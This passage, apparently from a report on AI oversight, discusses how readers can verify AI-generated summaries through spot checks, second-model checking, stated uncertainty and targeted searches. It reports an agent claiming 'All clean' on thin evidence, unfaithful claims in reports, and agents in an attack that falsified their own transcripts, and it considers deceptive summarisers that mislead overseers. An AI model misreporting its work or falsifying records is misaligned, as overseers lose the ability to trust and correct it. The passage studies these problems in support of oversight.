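A link to a source helps only if the source supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports how two models, since replaced by newer ones, did on research questions. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong references 7% of the time, down from 38.6% without it. But its rate of content unsupported by the source was still 29.5%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's was 51.6%. A reader who checked only that the links led to real papers would have missed most of the problems.

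Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should show the evidence beside each claim and list what the agent hasn't checked. One agent ran a program that looks for faults in code, kept only a line stating that the program had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". If the report had included that line beside the claim, a reader could have seen that the line was evidence only that the check had run. Nobody has tested whether such reports lead people to better decisions.

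### Spot checks

Suppose a reader picks 60 claims at random, compares each with its source and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the claims is wrong, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. It falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The reader can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the claims are wrong. In a report with 1,000 claims, that still allows nearly 50 errors. One error among the 60 would raise the limit to just under 8%.

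The calculation holds only if the claims are drawn at random, which they aren't if the reader checks only the first page or the summariser chooses which claims to support with links. Errors also tend to cluster. Yang and colleagues found three or more unfaithful claims in 57 of the reports they examined, so sixty claims from three reports would reveal less about a large collection than sixty from different reports.

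Readers also make mistakes. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the whole article caught 74% of the wrong answers. At that rate, finding no errors in 60 checks would show only that the error rate is below about 6.6%.

Spot checks work best when errors are common. Judging by the published scores, about a fifth of the checkable claims in Yang and colleagues' main test were unfaithful. A random sample of ten would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one. To find omissions, the reader has to check random passages of the source against the summary.

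### A second summariser

A second model can check a summary against its source or write its own summary. Yang and colleagues tested the first, simpler option by giving GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the records behind them. When they just asked it to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of them. When they gave it a procedure based on the kinds of error they had already found, it flagged 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. These last two scores imply that it missed about 60 of roughly 480 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the model's, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

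A model can often find its own mistakes. When Zyskind had models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims about new questions. On questions he made by altering published ones, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 right ones. When he then built answers from these checks and the models' separate yes-or-no judgements, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that clearly stated that a question was open rose from 8% to 95%. Much of the problem therefore arises when the model writes the answer, and a separate check can correct it.

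Using a model from another developer has a further advantage. As *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes, models that judge summaries may favour their own output. Models with different training may also make different mistakes, but they won't be fully independent. Suppose each of two summarisers omits 30% of important events. If their omissions were independent, both would omit only 9%. But suppose that a fifth of the events are hard, so that each summariser omits 90% of those and 15% of the others. Each still omits 30% overall, but the share that both omit is

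0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.18,

twice as much. Agreement between two summaries is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement is more useful, because it shows the reader where to consult the source.

### Stated uncertainty

A summariser can warn readers which parts of its account are doubtful. In the reports that Smyth and colleagues studied, such warnings were informative, but agents gave them in only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews, so a missing warning is little reassurance. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Those models are now old, but the study shows why people should test confidence figures before relying on them.

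Cautious wording can mislead too. In Zyskind's test, the models' ordinary answers tended to acknowledge that a question was open while describing most of the work as already done. He had other AI models read the answers and advise on whether to pursue the project. After an unclear answer, 84% of them recommended explaining what was new about the project, compared with 23% after a clear one. Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar with the corrupted language examples, presenting conflicting evidence as a flexible word order. A reader may therefore learn more from asking separately for a direct judgement or a probability than from the tone of the summary.

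### Separate searches for rare events

If readers know what kind of event would change their decision, they can have a model search for it instead of relying on the summary. *Gavel* supports this approach. A model went through each legal case in chunks and updated a checklist of items such as settlements and related cases. The checklists captured 28.2 percentage points more of the relevant information than summaries by five leading models did on average. This was a relative gain of 60%, which implies that the checklists captured about 75% of the information and the summaries about 47%.

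Part of the gain probably came from the format, since a checklist has room for details that a summary would leave out to save space. The search still missed about a quarter of the information even though the researchers knew exactly what they wanted, whereas an overseer looking for misconduct by an agent has no complete checklist.

### If the summariser means to mislead

Summaries help an overseer only if the summariser is trying to be accurate. A deceptive summariser could describe safe and dangerous work in the same way, because it has more information about the material than the reader and decides what the reader sees. The error rates in this section come from models that, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to deceive their readers, so the rates don't show how well the safeguards would work against a model that was.

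Readers can rely on a summariser's stated uncertainty only if the summariser is honest. Source links also depend partly on its honesty, because it chooses which sources to show. Spot checks and separate searches depend on it less, provided that the reader controls them and the original records are intact. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified their own transcripts, so readers can't assume that the records are intact. A second summariser adds protection only if it is honest. An overseer who can't rule out deception therefore needs some evidence that the summariser neither wrote nor selected, such as logs from a separate system that the agents can't change.
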